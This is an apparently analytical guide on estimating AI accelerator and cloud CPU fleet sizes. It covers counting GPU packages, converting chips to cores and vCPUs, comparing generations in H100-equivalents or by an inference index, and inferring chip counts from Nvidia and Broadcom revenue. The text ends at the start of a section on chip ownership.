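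The money and the chips must cover the same period. Huang expected $500 billion from Blackwell and early Rubin sales, and his forecast included 20 million GPUs. The $500 billion covered all of 2025 and 2026, including chips already shipped, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*. Divided by 20 million, it gives $25,000, which is too low for a package. If each package counts as two GPUs, there are 10 million packages at $50,000 each, which is within the range of about $36,000 to $55,000 per GPU in Epoch AI's collected prices for complete racks. Huang at one point said that the $500 billion was for the next five quarters, which Nvidia's finance team corrected. Dividing it by only the 14 million GPUs that had yet to ship gives about $36,000, which looks like a normal price for a package and would suggest that he was counting packages.

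Rack installations also fit 3 million packages better than 6 million. At 72 packages per rack, 6 million would fill about 83,000 racks and 3 million would fill about 42,000. According to Nvidia, the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 of these racks a week by April 2025. At that pace, the higher count would take about 83 weeks and the lower one about 42, and Blackwell had been in production for about a year. This evidence is weaker than the price test because the pace changed over the year and Nvidia sold some Blackwells outside these racks.

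Dividing a site's power by its chip count can help show what was counted as one chip. NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt data center, or 2.5 kilowatts each. In his October speech, Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt site would hold about 8,000 Rubin racks. With 72 packages per rack, that is 1.7 kilowatts per package. The two figures differ by a factor of almost 1.5 even though both count packages, so this test can easily miss a factor of two, but it is better at catching larger mistakes, such as confusing racks with servers.

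Published performance figures, when available, show more clearly what a chip count refers to. NVIDIA rates the 40,000 GPUs at a combined 2 zettaflops, or 2 million petaflops, for running models with 4-bit numbers. That is 50 petaflops each, the same rating CRN Asia gives for one Rubin package, so the 40,000 GPUs must be packages.

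## From chips to cores and vCPUs

Once an estimator knows how many CPU packages an announcement covers, the next question is how much processing each one holds. For a total in cores, multiplying by the cores per chip is enough. A total in vCPUs needs two more factors:

**vCPUs = chips × cores per chip × threads per core × share of cores offered to customers**

A thousand Graviton5 chips, for example, come to 1,000 × 192 × 1 × 1 = 192,000 vCPUs. Dividing the number of vCPUs by the last three factors gives the number of chips.

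Chip makers publish the number of cores per chip, but clouds also use custom versions that have no public specification sheet. For these, the best clue to the core count is the size of the cloud's bare-metal instances, which give a customer access to the server without virtualization software in between.

AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 general purpose instances* lists the vCPUs, cores and threads per core for each size, and AWS's *VCpuInfo* describes an interface that programs can use to fetch the same numbers for any instance type. Google Cloud's *CPU platforms* gives a threads-per-core rule for each of Google's machine series.

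Cloud providers seldom publish the last factor, the share of cores they offer to customers. The estimator can calculate it by dividing the number of vCPUs in the largest instance by the number of threads in the server.

Inspecting a rented machine can show how many threads each core runs, but not necessarily how many cores the chip has. Classmethod's *EC2 M9g instances (Graviton5) are now GA* (2026) reports the output of a standard Linux command for describing the processor, run on the smallest Graviton5 instance. The output showed one thread per core, which is true of the whole chip, but only one core, because the instance had just one of the chip's 192.

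### When a vCPU is a core and when it is a thread

A vCPU is a core on every generation of Graviton. It is one of a core's two threads on AWS's Intel instances up to the M7i and its AMD instances up to the M6a. AWS made each vCPU a full core in the next AMD generation. The largest M6a has 192 vCPUs on 96 cores, while the largest M7a has 192 vCPUs on 192 cores. According to AWS re:Post, 16 vCPUs use 8 cores on a C6a or C6i instance but 16 cores on a C7a.

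The number of vCPUs per core can also differ between clouds for the same generation of chip. AMD's Turin processors can run two threads per core. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 M8a instances*, each vCPU on AWS's Turin instances is a physical core. On Google Cloud's C4D series, which also uses Turin, each vCPU is a thread, and the largest machine has 384 vCPUs. So 192 vCPUs of Turin are 192 cores at AWS and 96 cores on Google's C4D.

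| CPU | What one vCPU is |
|---|---|
| AWS Graviton, all generations | A core |
| AMD Turin at AWS (M8a) | A core |
| AMD Turin at Google | A thread on C4D, a core on H4D |
| Intel Granite Rapids at Google (C4) | A thread |
| Intel Xeon 6+ (efficiency cores) | A core, because each runs only one thread |
| Google Axion | A core |
| Microsoft Cobalt | A core |
| Nvidia Grace | A core |
| Nvidia Vera | A core or a thread, depending on the cloud |

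Vera is the hardest chip to convert to vCPUs. NVIDIA lists 88 cores and 176 threads per chip, so a cloud provider could sell it as 88 vCPUs or as 176. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google's first instance with Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs, the A5X, is already running, but Google's list of GPU machine types in October 2026 did not yet include it. Until cloud providers publish their instance sizes, an estimate in vCPUs has to allow for both figures. NVIDIA counts cores in its own marketing. It says that a rack of 256 Vera CPUs, which has 22,528 cores and 45,056 threads, supports "more than 22,500" software environments for agents at once.

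Customers can also switch off the second thread on many instances. At Google, this halves the vCPU count but leaves the physical cores and the price unchanged. AWS likewise charges most customers the same price, and still counts the default number of vCPUs toward the limit on how many instances a customer can run. An estimator should therefore use the default settings unless the announcement gives different ones.

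### Cores per chip, and why instances are not chips

AWS tripled the number of cores in a Graviton chip between the second generation and the fifth. The AMD and Intel figures are for the largest models, and many chips of the same generation have far fewer cores.

| CPU | Cores per chip | Threads per core |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton2 | 64 | 1 |
| Graviton3 | 64 | 1 |
| Graviton4 | 96 | 1 |
| Graviton5 | 192 | 1 |
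| AMD EPYC Turin | Up to 192 | 2 |
| Intel Granite Rapids | Up to 128 | 2 |
| Intel Xeon 6+ | Up to 288 | 1 |
| Nvidia Grace | 72 | 1 |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 2 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 1 |
| Google Axion | Not disclosed | 1 |

The largest standard instance has 192 vCPUs on both Graviton4 and Graviton5, but the number of chips differs. Takakuni (2026) explains in *AWS Graviton 5-powered M9g EC2 instances have been released in preview* that AWS reached 192 cores by connecting two 96-core chips in Graviton4, and uses a single chip in Graviton5. Ten thousand of these instances would be 20,000 Graviton4 chips or 10,000 Graviton5 chips. Assuming the same number of chips per instance would distort estimates of chips and anything derived from them, such as cost or factory output, but not estimates of cores.

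Most instances are much smaller than a chip, and an instance count alone is little help in estimating the number of chips. The software company Atlassian says on AWS's *Amazon EC2 M9g Instances* page that it has moved more than 3,000 instances to Graviton4. Those instances would fill about 31 chips if all were the smallest size, with one vCPU each, and 6,000 if all were the largest.

Core totals for a whole rack can be just as ambiguous. *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a design with up to 32,768 CPU cores, which could be 128 chips with 256 cores each or 256 chips with 128. If the chip model is known, dividing the total by the cores per chip gives the number of chips. *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements* (Martin, 2026) describes racks with more than 46,000 cores of Intel's Xeon 6+, or about 160 chips if they are the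 288-core version.

Neither conversion works well for Google's Axion. TechRadar reported in 2024 that Google would not say how many cores the chip has. Google Cloud's *Google Axion processors* lists C4A instances with up to 72 vCPUs, but an instance need not use the whole chip.

### The CPUs that come with accelerators

Anyone who rents an accelerator in the cloud also gets part of the host CPU, so a count of accelerators implies a count of vCPUs even when an announcement doesn't mention CPUs. AWS (in *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*), Google Cloud and Microsoft publish the figures for their Blackwell instances. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* lists 16 of Amazon's own Trainium2 accelerators per instance, and the price tracker CloudPrice lists 192 vCPUs for that instance in *p5en.48xlarge vs trn2.48xlarge*.

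| Accelerator | Cloud and instance | Accelerators | vCPUs | vCPUs per accelerator | Cores per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | AWS P5 | 8 | 192 | 24 | 12 |
| H100 | Google Cloud A3 | 8 | 208 | 26 | 13 |
| H200 | AWS P5en | 8 | 192 | 24 | 12 |
| H200 | Google Cloud A3 Ultra | 8 | 224 | 28 | 14 |
| H200 | Microsoft Azure ND H200 v5 | 8 | 96 | 12 | 12 |
| B200 | AWS P6-B200 | 8 | 192 | 24 | 12 |
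| B200 | Google Cloud A4 | 8 | 224 | 28 | 14 |
| B300 | AWS P6-B300 | 8 | 192 | 24 | 12 |
| GB200 | AWS P6e-GB200 | 4 | 144 | 36 | 36 |
| GB200 | Google Cloud A4X | 4 | 140 | 35 | 35 |
| GB200 | Microsoft Azure ND GB200 v6 | 4 | 128 | 32 | 32 |
| GB300 | Google Cloud A4X Max | 4 | 144 | 36 | 36 |
| GB300 | Microsoft Azure ND GB300 v6 | 4 | 128 | 32 | 32 |
| Trainium2 | AWS Trn2 | 16 | 192 | 12 | 6 |

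The last column assumes two threads per core on the Intel and AMD hosts at AWS and Google. Azure seems to count each physical core as one vCPU. Its H200 instance has 96 vCPUs, half as many as the AWS one, but Microsoft listed 96 "physical CPU cores" for an older instance with eight A100 GPUs that also has 96 in its name. If Azure still counts this way, the two H200 instances have the same number of cores.

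Counting threads also understates how much more CPU capacity comes with Nvidia's superchips. At AWS, a GPU in a GB200 system has one and a half times as many vCPUs as a B200 in an ordinary server, but three times as many cores. A hundred thousand GPUs would come with 3.6 million cores in GB200 systems and 1.2 million in ordinary B200 servers, or 36 and 12 cores per GPU. Both are below the 50–60 cores per accelerator implied by The Next Platform's figures for a whole data center, so on those figures a large part of the site's cores must be in separate CPU servers.

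The last factor in the formula differs across the three GB200 instances. Each instance has two Grace CPUs, with 144 cores in total. AWS offers customers all 144, Google offers 140 (97%) and Microsoft offers 128 (89%). For 100,000 GPUs, each cloud would have installed 50,000 Grace chips, but customers would see 3.6 million vCPUs at AWS, 3.5 million at Google and 3.2 million at Microsoft. An estimator who divided Microsoft's total by 72 cores per chip would get about 44,400 chips, 11% too few.

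The missing cores probably run the cloud's own software. Google's GB300 machine has the same two Grace CPUs as its GB200 machine and offers all 144 cores, but only as bare metal, without Google's virtualization layer. AWS moves much of this work to separate hardware, the Nitro System, which may be why it can offer every core on a virtual machine.

Vera Rubin systems keep the ratio of one CPU to two GPUs. Each CPU has 88 cores, so each GPU would come with 44 vCPUs if a cloud provider counted cores, or 88 if it counted threads. These figures include any cores the provider reserves for its own use.

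### An example: 300,000 CPUs of an unknown model

Suppose a company announces that it will rent out 300,000 CPUs without naming the chip model or the cloud that will run them. Each chip could have from 64 cores, as in Graviton2 and Graviton3, to 192, as in Graviton5 and the largest Turin, with one or two threads per core. The share of cores offered to customers could range from 128 out of 144, as with Grace on Azure, to all of them, as on AWS.

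- Lowest: 300,000 × 64 × 1 × 128/144 ≈ 17.1 million vCPUs
- Highest: 300,000 × 192 × 2 × 1 = 115.2 million vCPUs

The top of the range is 6.75 times the bottom. The chip model contributes a factor of 3, the number of threads per core a factor of 2 and the reserved cores a factor of 1.125. Because these factors multiply, it is fair to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the chip model accounts for 58% of the spread, the threads for 36% and the reserved cores for 6%. A chip with more than 192 cores and two threads per core would widen the range, but Intel's 288-core chip would not, because it has only one thread per core and would give at most 86.4 million vCPUs.

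Even partial information about the hardware narrows the range a good deal:

| What the estimator knows | vCPUs | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of chips | 17.1–115.2 million | 6.75 |
| An AMD chip with 96 cores, cloud unknown | 25.6–57.6 million | 2.25 |
| Graviton at AWS, generation unknown | 19.2–57.6 million | 3 |
| Graviton5 at AWS | 57.6 million | 1 |

The order date also makes the bottom of the range less plausible, because a company buying new chips in 2026 is unlikely to choose a 64-core Graviton2. Using the 88 cores of Nvidia's Vera as the lower limit would raise the low estimate from 17.1 to 23.5 million vCPUs. If the CPUs are at AWS, Graviton is a good first guess. It has made up more than half of the CPU capacity AWS added over the past three years, according to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores*.

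All of this assumes the company counted chips. If "CPUs" meant vCPUs, the whole announcement would amount to fewer than 1,600 Graviton5 chips. No range for the other factors can cover that possibility, so the estimator has to determine the unit first or work out the two cases separately.

### Why equal vCPU counts do not mean equal performance

Two threads on one core share most of its parts, so they do less work than two cores. AWS's *System Load and Compute Headroom* describes a test on two instances with eight vCPUs each, one with Graviton3 and one with an Intel processor. The testers compiled the same program up to eight times in parallel, with one vCPU for each compilation. With all eight vCPUs busy, each compilation on Graviton3 ran at 96% of the speed of one running alone. On the Intel instance, which had only four cores, each ran at 63%.

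Eight copies at 63% do the work of about five copies running alone. On four cores, that means the second thread added about 26% to each core's throughput. In AnandTech's *Google Announces AMD Milan-based Cloud Instances*, a 64-core AMD chip scored 219 on a benchmark with one thread per core and 255 with two, a gain of 16%. These two results imply that a single-thread vCPU is worth roughly 0.6 of a core on a fully loaded machine. On a lightly loaded machine it can be worth a whole core, because Linux gives each task its own core while free cores remain. The Intel instance in AWS's test kept up with Graviton3 until more than five of its eight vCPUs were busy.

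Converting everything to cores doesn't make the numbers comparable either. In a second test, the same two kinds of instance ran a simple web server. Graviton3 handled about 737,000 packets per second and Intel about 591,000. Graviton3 was 25% faster but had twice as many cores, so each Intel core did about 60% more work than a Graviton3 core. This evidence that Intel's cores were faster on this task is more convincing because AWS has an interest in showing Graviton at its best.

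Cores also improve from one generation to the next. AWS says that Graviton5 instances are up to 25% faster than Graviton4 instances with the same number of vCPUs. Among the customers it quotes, KBR measured a 19% gain on image processing, and Honeycomb got 36% more throughput per core. AWS chose which customers to quote, so these gains may be larger than is typical. Classmethod found that AWS charges 9% more per vCPU for Graviton5, which is well below the advertised performance gain. AWS's *Amazon EC2 M7a Instances* claims up to 50% higher performance than the M6a, but part of that gain must come from the switch in AMD instances from one thread per vCPU to one physical core, rather than from better cores.

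Vera's threads may behave differently from Intel's and AMD's. TechSpot reports that Nvidia physically divides key parts of each core between its two threads, while other designs have the threads take turns using those parts. This could make each thread's speed more predictable, but a thread still has only part of a core. If a cloud rented out a full Vera rack by the thread, it would have about 45,000 vCPUs, almost as many as an Intel rack with 46,000 efficiency cores. The Intel rack would have about twice as many physical cores, but Intel designs its efficiency cores to fit as many as possible on a chip, which makes each one somewhat slower. Only a test on the intended workload could show which rack does more.

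## From chips of different generations to computing capacity

For accelerators, the counterpart of cores per chip is H100e per chip. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, which is 1,979 trillion according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An 8-bit operation multiplies or adds numbers stored in eight bits each, a format that developers now widely use to train and run models. "Dense" means the chip works through every number. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" rates, which are twice as high because they apply only when the chip can skip half the numbers. Dividing a sparse rate by the H100's dense rate would double the estimate.

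The table applies the ratios for some common accelerators to an announcement of 400,000 chips.

| Accelerator | H100e per chip | 400,000 chips, in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 130,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 260,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1.0 | 400,000 |
| Nvidia B200 in an ordinary server | 2.3 | 0.9 million |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 0.9 million |
| Nvidia GPU in a GB200 or GB300 system | 2.5 | 1.0 million |

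If the company didn't name the chips, the total could be 260,000 H100e if they were all Trainium2, or 1 million if they were all GB200. The chip generation alone changes the total almost fourfold, nearly as much as the fivefold range of "hundreds of thousands".

The number format rarely affects these ratios, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the rate. For example, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for the B200. Halving that gives an 8-bit rate of 4,500 trillion, or 2.3 H100e. But some of the newest designs gain more speed at 4 bits than this rule predicts. Meta's planned MTIA 450 chip does six times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, instead of the usual four.

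This makes it hard to convert Nvidia's Rubin to H100e from its 4-bit rating alone, which is 50 petaflops (50,000 trillion operations per second). The usual rule of halving the 4-bit rate gives 25 petaflops at 8 bits, or 12.6 H100e. If Rubin has the same ratio of 4-bit to 8-bit speed as the MTIA 450, its 8-bit rate would be about a third of its 4-bit rate, or 8.4 H100e. A range of 8 to 13 H100e is reasonable until the estimator finds the 8-bit rating.

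### Inferring the generation

Knowing when GPUs were running can rule out some generations. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, the H100 in late 2022, the B200 in late 2024 and the B300 in mid-2025. GPUs already running in early 2024 therefore can't be Blackwells. But GPUs installed after a new generation launches may be older chips, because Nvidia was still selling Hoppers in late 2025, a year after the first Blackwells shipped.

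When two generations overlap, the supplier's sales mix can be used to estimate how many of a buyer's chips belong to each. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Blackwell brought in nearly 70% of Nvidia's data center computing revenue, while the H100 and H200 brought in 15–20% over the first half of the year. Most of the rest came from a weaker chip for China. By Epoch AI's price estimates, a Blackwell cost about 45% more than a Hopper. A buyer outside China who got the average mix would therefore have received about 73% Blackwells, for an average of 2.1 H100e per GPU. Large buyers may get new chips earlier than others, so their averages could be higher.

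The mix of chips can change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, or 2.5 H100e per chip. Shipments had risen by 65% from the previous quarter and their combined capacity had doubled, so the previous quarter's average was about 2.1 H100e per chip.

An estimator also has to distinguish a new order from a fleet built up over several years. In Epoch AI's model, OpenAI was using about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, which averages 1.6 H100e per GPU. An order placed at that time would have been mostly Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100e each. Applying 2.5 to the whole fleet would overstate its capacity by more than half.

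If the announcement names a site, the site's electrical power can help show which chips it holds. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment draws about 870 watts per Trainium2, 1,450 per Hopper and 2,090 per GPU in a GB200 system. A site with 300,000 chips and 300 megawatts of IT power has 1,000 watts for each chip, which is enough for Trainium2 but not for the other two.

A building's cooling is weaker evidence of which chips it holds. Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks need liquid cooling, so a building with only air cooling is more likely to hold older systems. But liquid-cooled racks can include equipment that passes their heat to the air. Meta designed such a version of its MTIA 400 rack so that it could install the chips quickly in older data centers.

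### Meta's "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips

MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) is Meta's own family of AI chips. On March 11, 2026, Meta announced four new generations and wrote that it had "deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in production". A reader could easily connect the number with the new chips, but the details in Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) point to older ones:

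| Chip | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| MTIA 100 and 200 | Earlier generations, already introduced |
| MTIA 300 | In production, for training ranking and recommendation models |
| MTIA 400 | Tested in the laboratory, not yet deployed |
| MTIA 450 | Planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Planned for 2027 |

The last three can't be part of the total. The MTIA 300 could be, but Meta (2026) also wrote that it uses the hundreds of thousands of chips to run finished models on posts and ads (inference). Since Meta was using the MTIA 300 for training, most of the chips were probably MTIA 100s and 200s.

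The MTIA 300 performs 1.2 petaflops in an 8-bit format (SiliconANGLE, 2026), or 0.61 H100e. Its predecessors are presumably slower. A fleet of 447,000 chips, the strict log-uniform median, would have about 270,000 H100e if all of them were MTIA 300s. If the average chip were a third as fast, which is only a guess, the fleet would have about 90,000 H100e. In GB200 systems, 447,000 GPUs would have 1.1 million H100e.

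Meta says that the MTIA 400 has "400% higher" 8-bit performance than the MTIA 300. Taken literally, that is five times as much, or about 3 H100e per chip. A future announcement of "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips could therefore mean several times as much computing capacity as the one in March.

Whether to count these chips depends on what the estimate covers. They belong in an estimate of all Meta's AI hardware, but Epoch AI leaves out chips used for ads and recommendations when it estimates the capacity of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

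### What peak operations leave out

A chip's peak rate is how fast it can calculate when it never has to wait for data. The chip often has to wait when a language model is writing an answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory.

The H100's specifications show how large the effect can be. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists its memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so at its peak rate the chip can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and applying it to a token takes only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so with a single user the chip would reach about 0.3% of its peak rate. Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to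 all their requests. On this simple calculation, keeping the H100 fully busy would take about 300 simultaneous requests.

Agents make it harder to combine so many requests. The chip also has to store and read each agent's context, the record of the task so far, and it can't share that work between users. In the test data described by NVIDIA (2026), the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at an agent's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. Two chips with the same peak rate can therefore perform quite differently in practice. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 and 43% more memory bandwidth, but both count as one H100e.

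The links between chips also matter, but H100e doesn't reflect them. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so several chips each hold part of it and exchange intermediate results for every token. Nvidia's fastest links connect eight H100s, compared with 72 GPUs in a GB200 or GB300 rack.

### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which covers memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the Index models how much agentic work each chip can handle, using the same workloads for every chip, and states the result as a multiple of one GB300. It distinguishes the number of requests a chip serves at once, the speed each user sees and the chip's total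 output, because raising one can lower another.

The gaps between chip generations are much larger in the Index than in peak 8-bit rates. A GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, but 2.5 times the peak 8-bit rate. The Index also separates chips that are nearly identical in H100e. A GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server, although their peak rates differ by only about 10%.

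| 400,000 chips of this type | GB300 equivalents by peak rate | GB300 equivalents by the Index |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| B300 in eight-GPU servers | 360,000 | 210,000 |
| GB300 in 72-GPU racks | 400,000 | 400,000 |

These three chips rank in the same order by both measures, but the ranking of two companies' fleets can depend on the measure. If one company has a million H100s and another has 100,000 GB300s, the first has four times as much capacity in H100e, but the second has two and a half times as much by the Index. The choice of measure also affects growth rates. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that peak computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same period.

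Test results support the direction of the change, but its size varies. AA-AgentPerf is a benchmark that counts how many coding agents a system can serve while meeting set response times. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300 served 57.5 agents and each H200 served 1.4. This ratio of 41 is well above the Index's 25, even though the H200 is better than the H100 at this kind of work. The required response times could explain part of the difference, since an older chip may have to serve very few agents to meet them.

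The gap between benchmark results and peak rates is even larger for Nvidia's newest generation. Nvidia compared Rubin with the GB300 on MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user. A system with 32 Rubins produced about 41,400 tokens per second, and one with 48 GB300s produced about 2,200. Rubin therefore produced 28 times as many tokens per second per GPU, although its peak 8-bit rate is probably only three to five times as high. Nvidia chose the minimum speed, and a lower one might have favored the GB300 more.

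### Why keep the simpler measure

The same hardware can have very different inference capacities depending on how its owner runs it. Nexithon Technologies cites two MLPerf results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. With five simultaneous requests, the platform produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times higher, at about 48,900 tokens per second, but each user got only 32 and often waited many seconds for the first token.

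Software and storage also affect computing capacity. The companies WEKA and Nebius tested an eight-GPU B300 server on coding agents and got 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour when they added shared storage for the agents' contexts. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result, but the test still shows that a chip's inference capacity can change after it is installed.

Chip rankings also depend on the purpose. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's chip came out slightly ahead, but Nvidia's system started its answers sooner. The university researchers quoted in EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) built a benchmark that covers several chip makers and found that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

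H100e avoids most of these problems. An estimator can calculate it from a specification sheet, and it doesn't change when software improves. It also suits training better than inference, because training processes many tokens at once and so uses more of a chip's arithmetic capacity. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin's gain on training benchmarks was at most twofold. The 28-fold figure from the inference test would be badly misleading for a company planning to train models on these chips.

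H100e is therefore a good default, particularly for comparisons with published data on chip sales and fleets. If the question is how many agents or users a fleet can serve, the estimator should give a second figure based on the Index. Identifying the chip generation correctly matters much more for this second figure, because mistaking H100s for GB300s causes a 2.5-fold error in H100e but about a 25-fold error in inference capacity.

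### CPU cores of different generations

CPU cores need a similar correction, though a much smaller one. The simplest method is to choose one generation as the reference and convert the others:

**reference cores = cores × performance per core ÷ performance per reference core**

AWS says Graviton5 delivers up to 25% more performance per vCPU than Graviton4, which would make ten million Graviton5 cores equivalent to at most 12.5 million Graviton4 cores. The customers AWS quotes reported gains both below and above 25%, so a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 is a reasonable starting range.

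The gain depends on the program partly because AWS didn't improve all parts of the chip equally. Graviton5 has twice as many cores as Graviton4, but its memory transfers data only 57% faster. Unless AWS also added more memory channels, each core has about a fifth less memory bandwidth. The cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) is five times as large, which makes up for some of this. Programs whose data fits in the cache should gain the most, and those that constantly read new data from main memory may gain less.

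The usual benchmark for general comparisons between makers is SPEC CPU 2017, a set of real programs such as a compiler and a video encoder. Its "rate" test runs many copies of each program at once and measures the work the whole machine completes. Dividing the score by the number of cores gives performance per core under full load, which is the right condition for a large fleet. The "speed" test would be misleading here because it measures how quickly a machine finishes one task at a time.

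A general benchmark may still poorly predict performance on agents' work, which ranges from compiling code to searching documents. Running the intended tools on one instance of each generation, with every vCPU busy, gives the best conversion factor. Without such a test, an error of 10 or 20% in this factor still matters little when the announcement gives the core count only as "tens of millions".

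## Estimating an undisclosed fleet from sales and spending

Many companies never announce a chip count, or announce one that covers only a single deal. An estimator can instead work from sales and spending. Chip suppliers publish their revenue every quarter, and journalists have reported what the leading AI developers pay for cloud computing. The estimator works out how many chips a supplier sold, then which companies own them, and then which companies use them. Each step has its own evidence and can be checked separately. If a developer rents nearly all its chips, the estimator can also calculate its fleet more directly from its cloud bill.

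### Step 1: chips sold

**chips sold = supplier's revenue × share from the product ÷ average price**

The revenue and the price have to cover the same goods. Nvidia's data center revenue includes networking equipment, which a GPU price usually leaves out. From February to October 2025, that revenue was $131.4 billion, of which $111.0 billion came from computing products, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the full $131.4 billion by a GPU price would overstate the number of GPUs by 18%. Computing revenue also includes a little software and cloud service, so the model counts only 95–99% of it as hardware.

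Nvidia doesn't regularly publish sales by chip model, but its executives say enough on earnings calls to allow a rough split. For the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, a simplified version of the calculation runs as follows:

- Computing revenue was $102.3 billion. At 97%, hardware brought in about $99.2 billion.
- The first Blackwells account for $11 billion of that.
- The H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, accounts for about 13% of computing revenue, or $13.3 billion.
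- That leaves $74.9 billion for the H100 and H200.
- At an average price of $28,200, Nvidia sold about 2.7 million of them.

Epoch AI also puts Hopper sales in 2024 at about 2.7 million. The H20 line has some outside support, because analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion. The average price is the weakest input, and a range of $25,000 to $32,000 gives 2.3 to 3.0 million GPUs.

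Jensen Huang's figures of 4 million Hoppers and $100 billion give an average of $25,000 each, but both figures are rounded, so the true average could be anywhere from $21,000 to $43,000. Press and analyst reports narrow this range, although some give the price of a GPU alone and others the price of a complete server divided by its number of GPUs. In 2023, SemiAnalysis put the GPUs in an eight-GPU H100 server at $24,000 each and the whole server at $34,000 per GPU. Most buyers got their servers from companies other than Nvidia, such as Dell, so Nvidia's revenue per GPU should be closer to the lower figure.

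| GPU | Price range in the model |
|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| GPU in a GB200 system | $33,000–42,000 |
| GPU in a GB300 system | $38,000–49,000 |

These ranges are not fully independent of Huang's count. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that a bug fix pushed the estimate of Hopper sales above the number Nvidia had disclosed, and that the modelers then slightly raised the chip prices they assumed. The close match for Hoppers is therefore partly a result of that adjustment.

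The same method gives a rough figure for the latest quarter. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 2026, almost as much as in the whole fiscal year of the example. If computing products still made up 80–85% of that revenue and every GPU was a GB300 sold at 2025 prices, Nvidia sold 1.7 to 2.4 million GPUs, or about 4 to 6 million H100e. Neither assumption is safe, because Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin racks by then, at prices the model doesn't cover, and its computing revenue also includes standalone CPUs.

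### Google's TPUs: a price built up from cost

Google designs its TPUs and buys most of them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. TPUs have no market price, so the model has to estimate both how much Google spends and what it pays per chip.

Google's spending on TPUs can be estimated from Broadcom's accounts. In its 2025 fiscal year, Broadcom had about $20 billion of revenue from AI chips and networking, and its executives said that custom AI chips made up 65–70% of such revenue. At 65%, that is $13 billion, of which Google's share was perhaps 90%, or about $12 billion. Google's share for 2024 needs less guesswork, because Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue for 2024 leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Google's capital spending (what it pays for buildings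 and equipment) grew by about 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending had grown at the same pace, it would have reached $12–13 billion.

For the price, Epoch AI adds up the costs of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. A TPUv7 comes to $4,600–5,500. Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, is probably 50–65%, and the conversion is:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

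At a cost of $5,000 and a margin of 60%, the chip's price is $12,500. A common mistake is to add 60% to the cost, which gives $8,000. The full model gives a median price of about $12,000 and a range of $9,800 to $14,700. Outside estimates include $12,000 and $13,000, but one research firm estimated $8,000.

The estimated number of chips also depends on the mix of generations, since $12 billion would buy a million TPUv7s or 2.9 million of the cheaper TPUv6e. The mix affects estimates of computing capacity even more. In January 2026, the modelers revised their assumptions about the mix and Broadcom's margins, which raised their estimate of TPU units by 5% and their estimate of capacity by 36%.

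An estimator can no longer assign nearly all of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to Google, because Broadcom now has more customers. Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* (2026) reports AI revenue of $16.7 billion for the fiscal quarter reported in September. On the earnings call, chief executive Hock Tan described growing shipments of TPUs to Anthropic and of custom chips to OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

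### Step 2: who owns the chips

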